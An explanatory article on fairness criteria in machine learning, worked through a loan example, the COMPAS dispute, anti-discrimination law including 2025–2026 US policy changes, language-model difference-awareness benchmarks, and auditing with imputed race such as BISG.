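# Fairness Criteria in Machine Learning: Sensitive Attributes, Group and Individual Fairness, and Trade-offs Among Objectives

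## Scores, errors and base rates: what the definitions are built from

Research on fairness in machine learning studies how predictive models affect different people and groups, and what would make those effects just. The field developed around decisions with serious consequences. Banks use models to score loan applicants, employers use them to sort résumés, and many American courts consult them when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. The main worry is discrimination, since a model may systematically disadvantage people of one race, sex or religion even if nobody intended it.

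Checking whether a model is fair requires a condition that data can satisfy or violate, which researchers call a fairness criterion. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (Procaccia and de Raaij, 2026), a set of Harvard lecture notes, reports dozens of proposed criteria over the past decade and no agreement on the right one. But the proposals share most of their parts, which a single loan example can introduce.

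### Features, scores and cut-offs

A lender knows some features, X, of each applicant, such as income and past debts. The lender wants to predict the outcome, Y, which is recorded in the data as 1 if the applicant repays and 0 if not. The sensitive attribute, A, is a personal characteristic, such as race, sex or disability, for which unequal treatment is legally or morally suspect. It may or may not be among the features.

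A model turns the features into a score, S, usually an estimate of the probability that Y = 1 for someone with those features. The lender then picks a cut-off and approves everyone who scores above it. The decision is Ŷ (read "Y-hat"), which is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal.

The cut-off depends on what mistakes cost. In *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan imagine a lender that loses six times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. If an applicant's chance of repaying is s, the average profit from lending is s − 6(1 − s), which is positive only when s exceeds 6/7, or about 86%. A lender that lost less on each default would set a lower cut-off for the same scores. According to Procaccia and de Raaij, a common American cut-off for loans at the best rates is 620 on the FICO credit scale, which runs from 300 to 850. That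 score corresponds to a default rate of 18%.

This set-up assumes that the decision does not change the outcome. According to *Classification*, this assumption often fails in practice. For example, a college that predicts which students will drop out may then help them, so that fewer of them drop out.

### The loan example

Take 200 applicants, 100 in group A and 100 in group B. (The letter A on its own means the sensitive attribute; "group A" is one of its two values.) In group A, 60 would repay. In group B, 30 would. The lender applies a decision rule, Rule 1, with these results:

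| | Group A, would repay | Group A, would default | Group B, would repay | Group B, would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 48 | 8 | 24 | 14 |
| Refused | 12 | 32 | 6 | 56 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 30 | 70 |

The loan applicants in each group fall into four categories. Approved applicants who repay are true positives, and those who default are false positives. Refused applicants who would have repaid are false negatives, and those who would have defaulted are true negatives. All the usual rates are ratios of these counts.

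| Rate | What it measures | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Repayers among all applicants | 60/100 = 60% | 30/100 = 30% |
| Selection rate | Approvals among all applicants | 56/100 = 56% | 38/100 = 38% |
| True positive rate | Approvals among repayers | 48/60 = 80% | 24/30 = 80% |
| False positive rate | Approvals among defaulters | 8/40 = 20% | 14/70 = 20% |
| False negative rate | Refusals among repayers | 12/60 = 20% | 6/30 = 20% |
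| Precision | Repayers among approvals | 48/56 = 86% | 24/38 = 63% |
| Negative predictive value | Defaulters among refusals | 32/44 = 73% | 56/62 = 90% |

People often confuse the true positive rate with precision, and much of the controversy in this field depends on the difference. Both have the same numerator, the number of approved applicants who would repay. The true positive rate divides it by the number of all applicants who would repay, giving P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1), the probability of approval given repayment. Precision divides it by the number of all approved applicants, giving P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1), the probability of repayment given approval. An applicant who knows she would repay has reason to care about the true positive rate, while a lender reviewing its existing loans will care more about precision.

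Rule 1 has the same error rates in both groups, but approved applicants are much more likely to repay in group A than in group B because the base rates differ. The rule approves a fifth of the defaulters in each group. In group A, which has 40 defaulters, this produces 8 bad loans alongside 48 good ones. In group B, which has 70, it produces 14 bad loans alongside 24 good ones. The lender cannot remove the gap in base rates by moving the cut-off, because base rates describe the applicants. Whether Rule 1 is fair depends on which rows of the table should match, and researchers have grouped the answers into three families: equal selection, equal error rates and equal meaning of scores.

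Real tables are harder to fill in because a lender rarely learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so the bottom row is partly guesswork. Rates calculated from small groups are also imprecise. If the 30 repayers in group B were a random sample from a larger population, the true positive rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, warns that audits of small subgroups often flag violations that are essentially noise, and proposes statistical tests that adapt to the size of the group.

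### Label bias

In practice, Y is a database entry that stands in for something nobody measured directly, though so far we have treated it as the truth about each applicant. *Classification* uses credit data published by the US Federal Reserve. In these data, a person is labeled a bad risk if they fell 90 days behind on at least one account, or had a new public record item or collection agency account. A borrower who fell that far behind and later paid in full therefore gets the same label as one who never paid.

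In other fields, the measured outcome is further from the outcome of interest. In the standard example, from the textbook's *Introduction*, developers of risk scores use arrests because nobody can observe who committed a crime. Employers use performance reviews, sales figures or their own past hiring decisions as proxies for how good a worker is. Hospitals have used future spending on a patient as a measure of medical need, but *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) notes that white patients, on average, spend more than equally sick Black patients.

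Data have label bias when the recorded outcome departs from the intended outcome in ways that differ between groups. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) distinguishes this from label noise, which covers any disagreement between the recorded label and the intended one. Many papers call the recorded outcome a "proxy", but the field also uses that word for a feature, such as a postcode, that carries information about race.

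In the loan example, suppose Y comes from credit files, and ten of the 70 recorded defaulters in group B had in fact paid their debts, but a collection agency never corrected the files. Suppose also that Rule 1 refused all ten. Group B then has 40 real repayers, of whom the lender approved 24, so the real true positive rate is 60%, not 80%. The real false positive rate is 14/60, or 23%. An auditor working only from the files would still find rates of 80% and 20% in both groups, report that the error rates match, and have no way to detect the mistake. Of the rates in the table above, only the selection rate is unaffected, because it does not use Y.

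Errors in the features can also hurt one group more than another. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) gives the example of measuring job stability by days worked in the past three years, which counts against women who took maternity leave. But the *Introduction* treats errors in the outcome as more serious, because they always push predictions away from what the developer meant to predict, while errors in other attributes may not.

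In experiments reported in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), researchers changed a growing share of a disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative and trained models on the altered data. Even weak label bias could noticeably worsen fairness, and its effect was considerably stronger than that of underrepresenting the group in the data. The group's true positive rate worsened most.

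Isley and colleagues ran a more realistic test on 1,112 real applications to a master's programme in public policy. They treated the admissions officers' scores, on a scale from 4 to 20, as the truth. They then raised men's scores and lowered women's by an average of up to 2.5 points, and trained models on the altered scores. The models reproduced this bias even though they weren't given the applicants' gender, because the text of an application reveals it almost perfectly. By the paper's formula, switching an application's gender cues from female to male would raise its predicted score by about 3.9 points when the added bias was strongest. Real prejudice is presumably less uniform than this artificial bias, but the mechanism does not depend on the bias being uniform or artificial.

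Adding features normally improves predictions, but label bias can make them worse. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) simulated people whose neighbourhoods differed in how heavily police patrolled them. Knowing the neighbourhood improved predictions of arrest, since people in a heavily policed area are more likely to be arrested again. It made predictions of criminal behaviour worse, but a developer with only arrest data would have seen the improvement and kept the feature.

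### The COMPAS dispute

These distinctions became a public quarrel in 2016. COMPAS is a risk assessment tool from the company Northpointe that gives defendants a score from 1 to 10 for how likely they are to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica obtained scores for people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and followed their records for two years. It counted a new arrest as reoffending and any score above 4 as "higher risk". Here are the results, which ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* sets out:

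| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (arrested again) | 51% | 39% |
| Higher-risk label among those not arrested again | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Low-risk label among those arrested again | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Arrested again among those with a higher-risk label | 63% | 59% |

The "positive" outcome was repayment in the loan example, but here it is reoffending, and a "yes" is a label that may keep someone in jail. A false positive in lending is a person who got a loan and did not repay it. In Broward County it was a person whom the tool marked as dangerous but the police did not arrest again. ProPublica's best-known comparison, false positive rates of 44.9% and 23.5%, therefore corresponds to refusing applicants who would have repaid.

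ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants because it wrongly labeled them higher-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe replied that its scores meant the same thing in both groups, since defendants labeled higher-risk were arrested again at about the same rate whatever their race. The last row of the table roughly confirms this, and other researchers found the same for individual scores from 1 to 10. COMPAS therefore has roughly equal precision and unequal error rates, the reverse of Rule 1.

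Some critics argued that ProPublica's cut-off of 4 was too low, but Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that the error rates stayed clearly unequal at a cut-off of 7. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how ProPublica had assembled its data, which inflated the overall two-year reoffending rate to 45.1%, against 36.2% after correction. The mistake affected precision but barely changed the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated only among people who share an outcome and so depends little on how common that outcome is. Neither objection overturns ProPublica's central finding or Northpointe's reply, and Chouldechova proved that with base rates this far apart, no imperfect tool could have satisfied both sides.

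Both sides' figures are subject to label bias because both count arrests. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) traces the real fault of COMPAS to the human decision to use rearrest as a measure of reoffending. One possible fix is to count only arrests for violent crime, which some criminologists have regarded as nearly free of racial bias. But *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) argues that the reliability of rearrest remains unclear without evidence on how the chance of arrest varies. Arrests for violent crime are also much rarer, so a developer who switches to them gets a more meaningful outcome but less data to learn from.

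### The earlier debate over tests

Psychologists studying educational and employment tests faced the same problem half a century earlier. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, begin their history with the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which put such tests under legal suspicion. In 1966 Anne Cleary called a test biased if its predictions were consistently too high or too low for one group. She compared SAT scores with college grades at three institutions and found little evidence of such bias. Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that her approach ignored what happens when groups have different base rates. He wanted the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed to be the same in each group. (Rule 1 fails this criterion, with ratios of 56/60 in group A and 38/30 in group B.) The same year Richard Darlington expressed Cleary's and Thorndike's ideas in a common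 notation and proved them incompatible unless the test predicts perfectly or the groups do not differ in the outcome. Nancy Cole proposed equal true positive rates in 1973. The *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted its March 1976 issue to the subject, after which research on such definitions mostly stopped. Several participants had come to think that each formula contained a value judgement that statistics could not settle. In 2001 Cole wrote that some thirty years of work had not "produced clear procedures to avoid unfairness". Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, still call the debate unresolved.

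## Sensitive attributes: whether a model may use them

The loan example divides applicants by a sensitive attribute but does not explain why race counts as one and height does not. Most developers take their list of sensitive attributes from a statute. American lenders must follow the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which in 1974 covered only sex and marital status. Two years later Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin, age, receipt of public assistance and the exercise of rights under consumer credit law. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) gives the full list in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which amends the regulation it uses to apply the Act.

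There are two competing accounts of what the attributes on such a list have in common. The first is that nobody chooses them, so it is wrong to judge people by them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, leans toward this account. Its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*, from August 2026, quotes a presidential order that objects to decisions based on "irrelevant immutable characteristics". This account fits race and national origin well but fits religion, marital status and public assistance poorly, since people can change all three. It also doesn't explain why height is missing from the list.

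The other account is that the list consists of attributes institutions have historically used to exclude people. In their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* (September 2026), fourteen state attorneys general describe exclusion that contributes to inequality and segregation across generations. This account better explains why religion is on the list. But ECOA protects men as well as women, and white applicants as well as Black ones, which is odd if the purpose is to help groups with a history of exclusion.

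These accounts lead to different answers about whether a model may use race. If the wrong lies in judging people by an unchosen trait, any use of the trait is suspect, even to help a disadvantaged group. Legal scholars call this position anti-classification. Under the other position, anti-subordination, the wrong lies in keeping a group down, so a use of the trait should be judged by its effect. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) finds that anti-classification is firmly built into American constitutional law, though with exceptions. Credit law also makes an exception for age, which a scoring system may use provided that it never counts old age against an applicant.

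### Unawareness

The simplest rule for models is to leave the sensitive attribute out. To state it exactly, split each person's features x into a protected part and an unprotected part, x = (x_p, x_u), and let d(x) be the decision. A decision rule satisfies unawareness, or anti-classification, when

d(x) = d(x′) for all x and x′ such that x_u = x′_u.

Two loan applicants with the same income and debts must then get the same decision, even if one is in group A and the other in group B. An auditor can test this by changing the group recorded in an applicant's file and running the model again. This is much easier than working out how the applicant's life would have gone had she been of another race. The test needs no repayment data, so label bias cannot distort it, although label bias may still have distorted the model.

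Unawareness is attractive partly because it looks like the plainest form of equal treatment. An applicant can understand the promise "we do not look at your race" without any statistics, which gives her some reason to trust the lender. The lender also gets a rule it can follow. American credit law already imposes roughly this rule, since age is the only one of ECOA's prohibited bases that a scoring system may include as a variable.

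But equal treatment in this sense is valuable only if identical features mean the same thing in both groups, and the applicant's trust is justified only if the model cannot infer the excluded attribute from the remaining features. A ban on one variable also gives clear guidance only if the law is equally clear about proxies for it.

### Proxies and redundant encodings

Until the 1960s, officials in parts of the United States kept Black citizens from voting with literacy tests that did not mention race. A model can also discriminate without taking the sensitive attribute as an input, by accident or design. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, show how with one line of algebra. Suppose the other features, x_u, redundantly encode the sensitive attribute a, meaning that a = g(x_u) for some function g. Then for any rule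 f(x_u, a) that uses the attribute openly, the rule f̃(x_u) = f(x_u, g(x_u)) makes the same decisions without taking the attribute as an input.

In the loan example, suppose everyone in group B lives in one of three postcodes and nobody in group A does. A lender can then set a stricter cut-off for group B by applying it to those postcodes. This rule passes the test for unawareness, because two applicants who match on every feature except group also share a postcode and so face the same cut-off. Lipton and colleagues argue that it should be no less legally suspect than a rule that uses group membership openly.

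Features usually encode a sensitive attribute only partially, though the admissions essays that Isley and colleagues studied encoded gender almost perfectly. Several researchers have proposed ways to ban proxies as well, but they disagree on what a proxy is. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that nearly every commonly used feature is at least somewhat correlated with group membership, and that some strongly correlated features, such as education in hiring, may still be legitimate. A lender that dropped every correlated feature would probably have to drop income. Lawyers usually ask whether the decision maker meant the feature to stand in for the protected trait. That question makes sense for the official with the literacy test, but a model can pick up a correlation that nobody intended.

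Leaving out information can also be a way to discriminate. A bank could score applicants by neighbourhood alone and ignore their income and credit history. It could truthfully report that race was not an input, but creditworthy minority applicants in high-risk neighbourhoods would be denied loans they might have received had the bank considered their finances.

### Sex and the risk of reoffending

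Unawareness can harm the group it is meant to protect even when no feature acts as a proxy for the sensitive attribute. In the best-known example, women in many American jurisdictions reoffend less often than men with the same age, criminal history and record of substance use. A model that is not given the defendant's sex predicts the average risk for men and women with the same record, so it overstates the risk for women and understates it for men.

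Corbett-Davies and Goel found this pattern in COMPAS scores from Broward County, the data behind the ProPublica dispute. Fewer than 50% of the women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men with that score. Women who scored 7 reoffended about as often as men who scored 5, and this gap of about two points appeared across the whole scale. A judge who detained everyone above a fixed score would therefore jail some women while releasing men who posed a higher risk.

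Wisconsin responded by using separate risk assessment tools for men and women. The state's supreme court approved this practice in *State v. Loomis* (2016), reasoning that greater accuracy benefits defendants as well as the courts. The defendant argued only that it violated due process, so the court did not decide whether it violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

The same thing can happen in lending. Suppose 40 of the 200 loan applicants have identical incomes and debts, 20 in each group, and that 15 of the 20 in group A would repay, compared with 18 of the 20 in group B. The lender from the earlier example breaks even at a repayment probability of 6/7, or about 86%. A blind model gives all 40 applicants a score of 33/40, or 82.5%, so the lender refuses them all. A model that used the group would score the group B applicants at 90%, and the lender would approve them.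 Leaving out the group therefore denies loans to 18 people in group B who would have repaid, even though group B as a whole repays less often than group A.

If the two figures were swapped, the aware model would approve the 20 applicants in group A and refuse the 20 in group B, who have the same incomes and debts. The argument from accuracy supports this just as strongly. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept the general principle that leaving out a protected trait will usually produce unjustified disparities when the trait adds predictive value. But many people who are comfortable with sex-specific scores that keep women out of jail would not accept race-specific scores that send more Black defendants to jail.

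Label bias is one reason to distinguish race from sex. Because the data record arrests, a model that uses a defendant's group will add any bias in policing to that group's scores. This is a serious worry for race, and it may also affect the comparison between men and women, since the Broward County figures cannot separate less offending by women from a lower chance of arrest when they offend.

Corbett-Davies and Goel also notice a tension between two common pieces of advice to developers, to train on representative data and to exclude protected attributes. If group membership added nothing to a prediction, a developer with enough data could train an accurate model on white men alone and apply it to everyone. Representative data matter most when the groups differ, which is also when excluding the attribute does the most damage.

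### Models that are blind only in form

Some researchers have tried to equalize selection rates by using the sensitive attribute to train a model but withholding it when the model makes decisions. Lipton and colleagues call these methods disparate learning processes. Because the model does not receive the attribute as an input, it satisfies unawareness, and it can raise a group's selection rate only by giving more weight to features that are common in that group.

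To show what this can lead to, the researchers simulated 2,000 job candidates. Past employers had hired on work experience alone, and men averaged 11 years of it and women 5. Women also had longer hair, which had played no part in past hiring. A published method of this kind nearly equalised the hiring rates by favouring long hair. It rejected several women with more than 12 years of experience because their hair was short, although the old process would have hired them. It also hired some long-haired men who had too little experience to be hired under the old process.

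Because employers are unlikely to record hair length, the researchers also tested the method on about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science. Faculty had admitted men and women at nearly the same rate, so the researchers added bias by changing a quarter of the admitted women to rejections, and then trained models on the altered data. The other features, such as country and research interests, revealed gender only weakly. Even so, the method mostly helped applicants whose features were more typical of women and hurt those whose features were more typical of men. Five of the 43 applicants it newly rejected were women, the group it was meant to help, although this is a small number and the bias was artificial.

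*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) argues that, over time, this method could entrench the pattern it was supposed to remove. The method favours applicants to fields that women have historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over applicants to male-dominated fields, such as machine learning. A woman who wanted to enter machine learning would therefore be worse off.

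Lipton and colleagues also prove that openly using a separate cut-off for each group is at least as accurate as any blind rule that approves the same share of each group. Let p be an applicant's true probability of repaying, given both features and group. Approving an applicant rather than rejecting them changes the expected number of correct decisions by an amount proportional to p − 0.5. With the shares fixed, the lender therefore maximises accuracy by approving the applicants with the highest p in each group, which means using one cut-off per group. A blind rule that approves different people must reject someone with a higher p than someone it approves in the same group. Separate cut-offs also keep the order of applicants within each group, so no experienced woman is rejected in favour of a less experienced one because of her hair.

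In the admissions data, a model with no correction admitted women at 71.4% of the rate for men. The blind method could raise this to at most 77.6%. Separate cut-offs reached 78.3% with the same accuracy, and close to 100% while losing less than 1% in accuracy. On four of five public datasets, separate cut-offs achieved equal rates at the blind method's accuracy. The proof assumes that the developer knows the true probabilities, which is never exactly the case. It covers equal selection rates and equal false positive rates, but not every fairness criterion.

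### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

If separate cut-offs are better on these counts, the main reason to avoid them is legal. American law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, in which the decision maker openly uses the protected trait or deliberately uses a proxy for it. Disparate impact occurs when a practice that looks neutral harms a protected group without adequate justification, whatever the motive.

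The Supreme Court established the doctrine of disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company had required a high school diploma for promotion since 1955, a rule that excluded most of its Black employees. The Court found that the diploma had little to do with doing the job well and held the requirement illegal without asking why the company had adopted it. The company could have kept the requirement if the diploma had been necessary for the work. Congress wrote the doctrine into employment law in 1991, as JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) recounts.

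Unawareness resembles the legal ban on disparate treatment, and requiring equal selection rates resembles the ban on disparate impact. Lipton and colleagues warn against equating the technical criteria with the legal ones, and call the technical criteria "treatment parity" and "impact parity". If a lender deliberately uses postcodes to exclude group B, its blind model satisfies treatment parity but is still disparate treatment. A gap in selection rates violates impact parity but is legal if the lender can justify it.

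The two bans can conflict. Rule 1 approves 56% of group A and 38% of group B. A lender that fears a lawsuit over this gap could lower the cut-off for group B. Two applicants with the same finances would then get different answers because of their group, which is disparate treatment on its face. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a case about promotion exams for firefighters, that disparate-impact law puts a "racial thumb on the scales" because it pushes employers to look at racial outcomes and act on them. The FTC goes further and argues that racial balancing is the only reliable protection against disparate-impact claims, since almost any policy affects groups differently.

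*Griggs* suggests one reply, which is that Duke Power could have complied by dropping the diploma requirement for everyone, without considering any candidate's race. The state attorneys general describe the doctrine in these terms, as a way of removing barriers that are unnecessary when a less harmful option exists. But Scalia's argument also applies to this remedy, since the company would still be changing its policy because of racial outcomes. The two sides disagree about whether choosing a neutral rule with its effect on racial groups in mind counts as racial discrimination. Disparate learning processes raise the same question, because their developers use race or sex to choose the rule but not to apply it.

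### American law since 2025

The federal government now largely agrees with Scalia. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which makes it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and requires agencies to give low priority to enforcing it.

The CFPB then amended Regulation B in a rule published on 22 April 2026 and effective in July. Since 1977 the regulation had referred to an "effects test", meaning that a lender could be liable for disparate impact. The amended text states that ECOA provides no such test. The CFPB reasons that ECOA lacks the phrases about consequences found in other civil rights statutes, such as "otherwise adversely affect". Opponents, who wrote most of the roughly 64,500 public comments, replied that a 1976 Senate report had told courts to look at effects and had named *Griggs* as a guide. The CFPB gives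 the statute's wording more weight than the report. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows disparate impact claims.

The new rule still forbids neutral criteria that act as proxies if someone designed or applied them with the intention of "advantaging or disadvantaging" people based on protected traits. Read literally, "advantaging" could cover a lender that selects features to approve more of group B. The rule also restricts special purpose credit programs, which let lenders reserve loans for people who could not otherwise get them. For-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide eligibility. In August 2026 seven federal agencies withdrew a 2022 statement that had encouraged such programs, according to NCUA's *HUD Leads Interagency Rescission of 2022 Statement on Special Purpose Credit Programs* (2026).

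Two lawsuits challenge the rule. Fair housing organisations filed the first in Washington, D.C., on 27 May, as Casey (2026) reported in *Fair housing groups file lawsuit arguing a federal rule change removes protections*. The National Urban League and an association of community development corporations filed the second in Massachusetts on 29 October. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes their case against the rule's limits on special purpose programs and its removal of the effects test.

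Other agencies have moved in the same direction. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the federal guidelines on disparate impact in employment are unconstitutional. The opinion does not bind courts. Workers can still bring such claims themselves, according to *DOJ Concludes Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Is Unconstitutional*, a briefing by the law firm AGG. In August the FTC announced that it would no longer pursue disparate-impact claims in any context but would continue to bring cases of intentional discrimination in lending. The fourteen attorneys general responded in September that neither the president nor an agency can rewrite a statute, and that disparate impact remains the law under federal and state civil rights acts.

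A federal rule therefore forbids a lender in one of those fourteen states to use race as a variable, and a state prosecutor may still sue the lender over effects even though a federal regulator has abandoned the effects test. A mortgage lender must also consider the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court upheld disparate-impact claims in 2015. Checking for such effects requires knowing applicants' race, which lenders often have not recorded. Unawareness gives lenders legal clarity about which input variables they may use, but about little else.

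### Difference awareness in language models

A language model has no column for race that a developer could delete. Users mention groups in their questions, and the issue is whether this should affect the model's answer. Developers have mostly applied the ideal of unawareness to language models too. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and found that 32 treated any difference between groups as a fault. But ignoring differences can produce plain errors. One chatbot responded that military fitness requirements are the same for men and women, and another recommended the British actor Benedict Cumberbatch to play the last emperor of China.

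Wang and colleagues built eight benchmarks of 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. The right answer distinguishes between two groups in half of the questions and treats them alike in the other half. Four benchmarks are descriptive, with answers that depend on facts. One question asks which item a shop that bans headwear might refuse to let a job interviewee wear. The answer is a baseball cap, not a hijab, because employers must reasonably accommodate religious practice. The other four benchmarks are normative, with answers that depend on a stated value, such as the view that an assumption does more harm when it matches a stereotype.

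The researchers use two measures. Difference awareness is the share of questions calling for a distinction on which the model picks the correct group. Contextual awareness is the number of those correct answers divided by the sum of that number and the number of cases in which the model draws a distinction where none belongs. Suppose a model correctly answers 600 of the 1,000 questions that call for a distinction, and wrongly distinguishes in 200 of the 1,000 that don't. Its difference awareness is 60% and its contextual awareness is 600/800, or 75%. Guessing would score a third on both. A model that always treated groups alike would score zero for difference awareness but look perfect on most older benchmarks.

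The team tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, the two that did best on existing fairness benchmarks, scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on those benchmarks but rarely above 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness, which suggests that the failure comes from how developers train models to behave, not from a lack of knowledge. The scores are dated because current models are far more capable, but the lack of improvement in difference awareness gives little reason to expect that capability alone has solved the problem.

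Some of the answers scored as correct are open to dispute. One normative benchmark is based on the view that employers should make extra efforts to recruit under-represented groups, which a supporter of the 2025 executive order would reject. The legal questions are based on American law at the end of 2024, before the recent changes. A model's multiple-choice answers may also poorly predict how it behaves in ordinary conversation.

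These objections apply less to the factual questions, which produced the most telling result. The researchers added standard instructions to be unbiased, the kind developers use to make models fairer, to the prompts of three larger models. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case, most on the normative questions but also on the factual ones. When told to be unbiased, a model that had correctly answered that women were over-represented in an occupation would answer that neither sex was. When told to pay more attention to group differences, the models recognized more of the real differences but also drew more distinctions where there should have been none.

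## Checking fairness when the sensitive attribute is not recorded

An auditor cannot calculate the selection and error rates in the loan example without knowing which applicants belong to group A and which to group B. Many lenders don't have this information. American companies that issue credit cards or car loans generally may not ask applicants their race, although they may invite voluntary answers to check compliance. Mortgage lenders can collect it under a separate law. Health insurers lack race and ethnicity data on most of their members, partly because people fear that answering will expose them to discrimination. Even when an institution has such data, it may use categories that the people concerned reject.

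A rule of unawareness often keeps the sensitive attribute out of the audit as well as the model. An institution without this attribute can guess each person's group, report the range of gaps between groups that is consistent with its data, or train a model to protect every sizeable group without knowing who is in it.

### Guessing race from surname and address

The usual American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts with a Census Bureau table of the racial make-up of people with each common surname, and adjusts those figures for where the person lives. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) defines the ingredients. For a person with surname s who lives in area g, the probability of belonging to group r is

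P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / (the sum of the same product over all groups).

P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to group r. P(g | r) is the share of group r's whole population that lives in area g.

Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group A and 40% to group B. Her neighbourhood is home to 1 in 1,000 of all members of group A and 4 in 1,000 of all members of group B. Multiplying the two proportions for each group gives 0.6 × 0.001 = 0.0006 for group A and 0.4 × 0.004 = 0.0016 for group B. The probability that she belongs to group B is therefore 0.0016/(0.0006 + 0.0016), or 73%, although group A was more likely based on her surname alone.

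The formula assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race, which is false wherever families from one region or country have settled together. About 90% of voters have a surname that appears in the surname table, according to *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026), and the standard method gives everyone else the same generic starting probabilities.

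The CFPB used BISG in a case against the car lender Ally Bank, which settled for $98 million. Critics objected that the method exaggerates racial gaps. In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) traced much of this problem to how analysts use the probabilities BISG produces.

To see how, suppose the 200 loan applicants live in two neighbourhoods, North and South, and the lender applies Rule 1:

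| | North, group A | North, group B | South, group A | South, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 48 | 12 | 8 | 26 |
| Refused | 32 | 8 | 12 | 54 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 20 | 80 |

The lender approves 56% of group A and 38% of group B, a gap of 18 percentage points. An auditor who knows only each applicant's neighbourhood might assign applicants to their most likely group, counting everyone in North as group A and everyone in South as group B. The approval rates are then 60% and 34%, and the gap grows to 26 points because the auditor has moved 20 members of group B with a high approval rate into group A, and 20 members of group A with a low approval rate into group B. Chen and colleagues give an extreme case in which the lender approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one. The true gap is 40 points, but the auditor would report 100.

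They propose counting each person partly in both groups, so an applicant from North would count as 0.8 of a member of group A and 0.2 of a member of group B. In the table above, this gives approval rates of 54.8% and 39.2%, a gap of 15.6 points. The estimate is too low because the method uses one approval rate for everyone in a neighbourhood, whereas in South the lender approves 40% of group A and 32.5% of group B. Weighting gives the right answer only if the decision is unrelated to race among people with the same surname and address.

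Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 that recorded the applicants' race. They had no surnames, so they estimated race from the census tract alone. Assigning people to a group overstated the gaps in approval rates between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, and weighting understated them. The size of the overstatement depended on how certain the analyst had to be of someone's race before assigning them to a group. A 90% threshold left out 63% of applicants, and those who remained in the Black and Hispanic groups lived in areas where their own group predominated and approval rates were lower.

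The true gap need not lie between the two estimates. In another of the paper's examples, the lender favours the disadvantaged group within each neighbourhood. The true gap is 10 points, but the estimate is 46 with assignment and would be about 18 with weighting.

Recent work has done more to improve the guesses than to solve this problem. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) reports that language models infer race from names more accurately than BISG, even on voter files from Alabama and South Carolina that have never been posted publicly. But the models were asked to choose one category per name, so an auditor who used their answers would still be assigning each person to a single group. *STRATA* (2025) warns that greater overall accuracy does not remove the distortion if the remaining errors mostly misclassify minority applicants as members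 of the majority. It also cites a study of small-business lending in which errors in guessed race biased the measured approval gaps by up to 43%.

BIRDiE, a newer estimator, corrects the bias in weighting by using surnames as a separate source of information about race. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) points out that when a woman takes her husband's surname, the name reflects his race. Its author expects the resulting bias to persist under BIRDiE, and to be worst for groups whose women most often marry men of another race and take their name. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (2025) used health records to test a version of BISG that adds first names. For patients in the "Other" category, it scored 34 on a standard measure of accuracy, where random guessing scores 50.

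### Reporting a range instead of a number

Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, argue that the auditor should stop looking for a single figure for the gap between racial groups. The lender's files link addresses and surnames to decisions, and the census links them to race, but neither source links race directly to decisions. Several different gaps are therefore consistent with the auditor's data, and collecting more applications of the same kind would not show which is correct.

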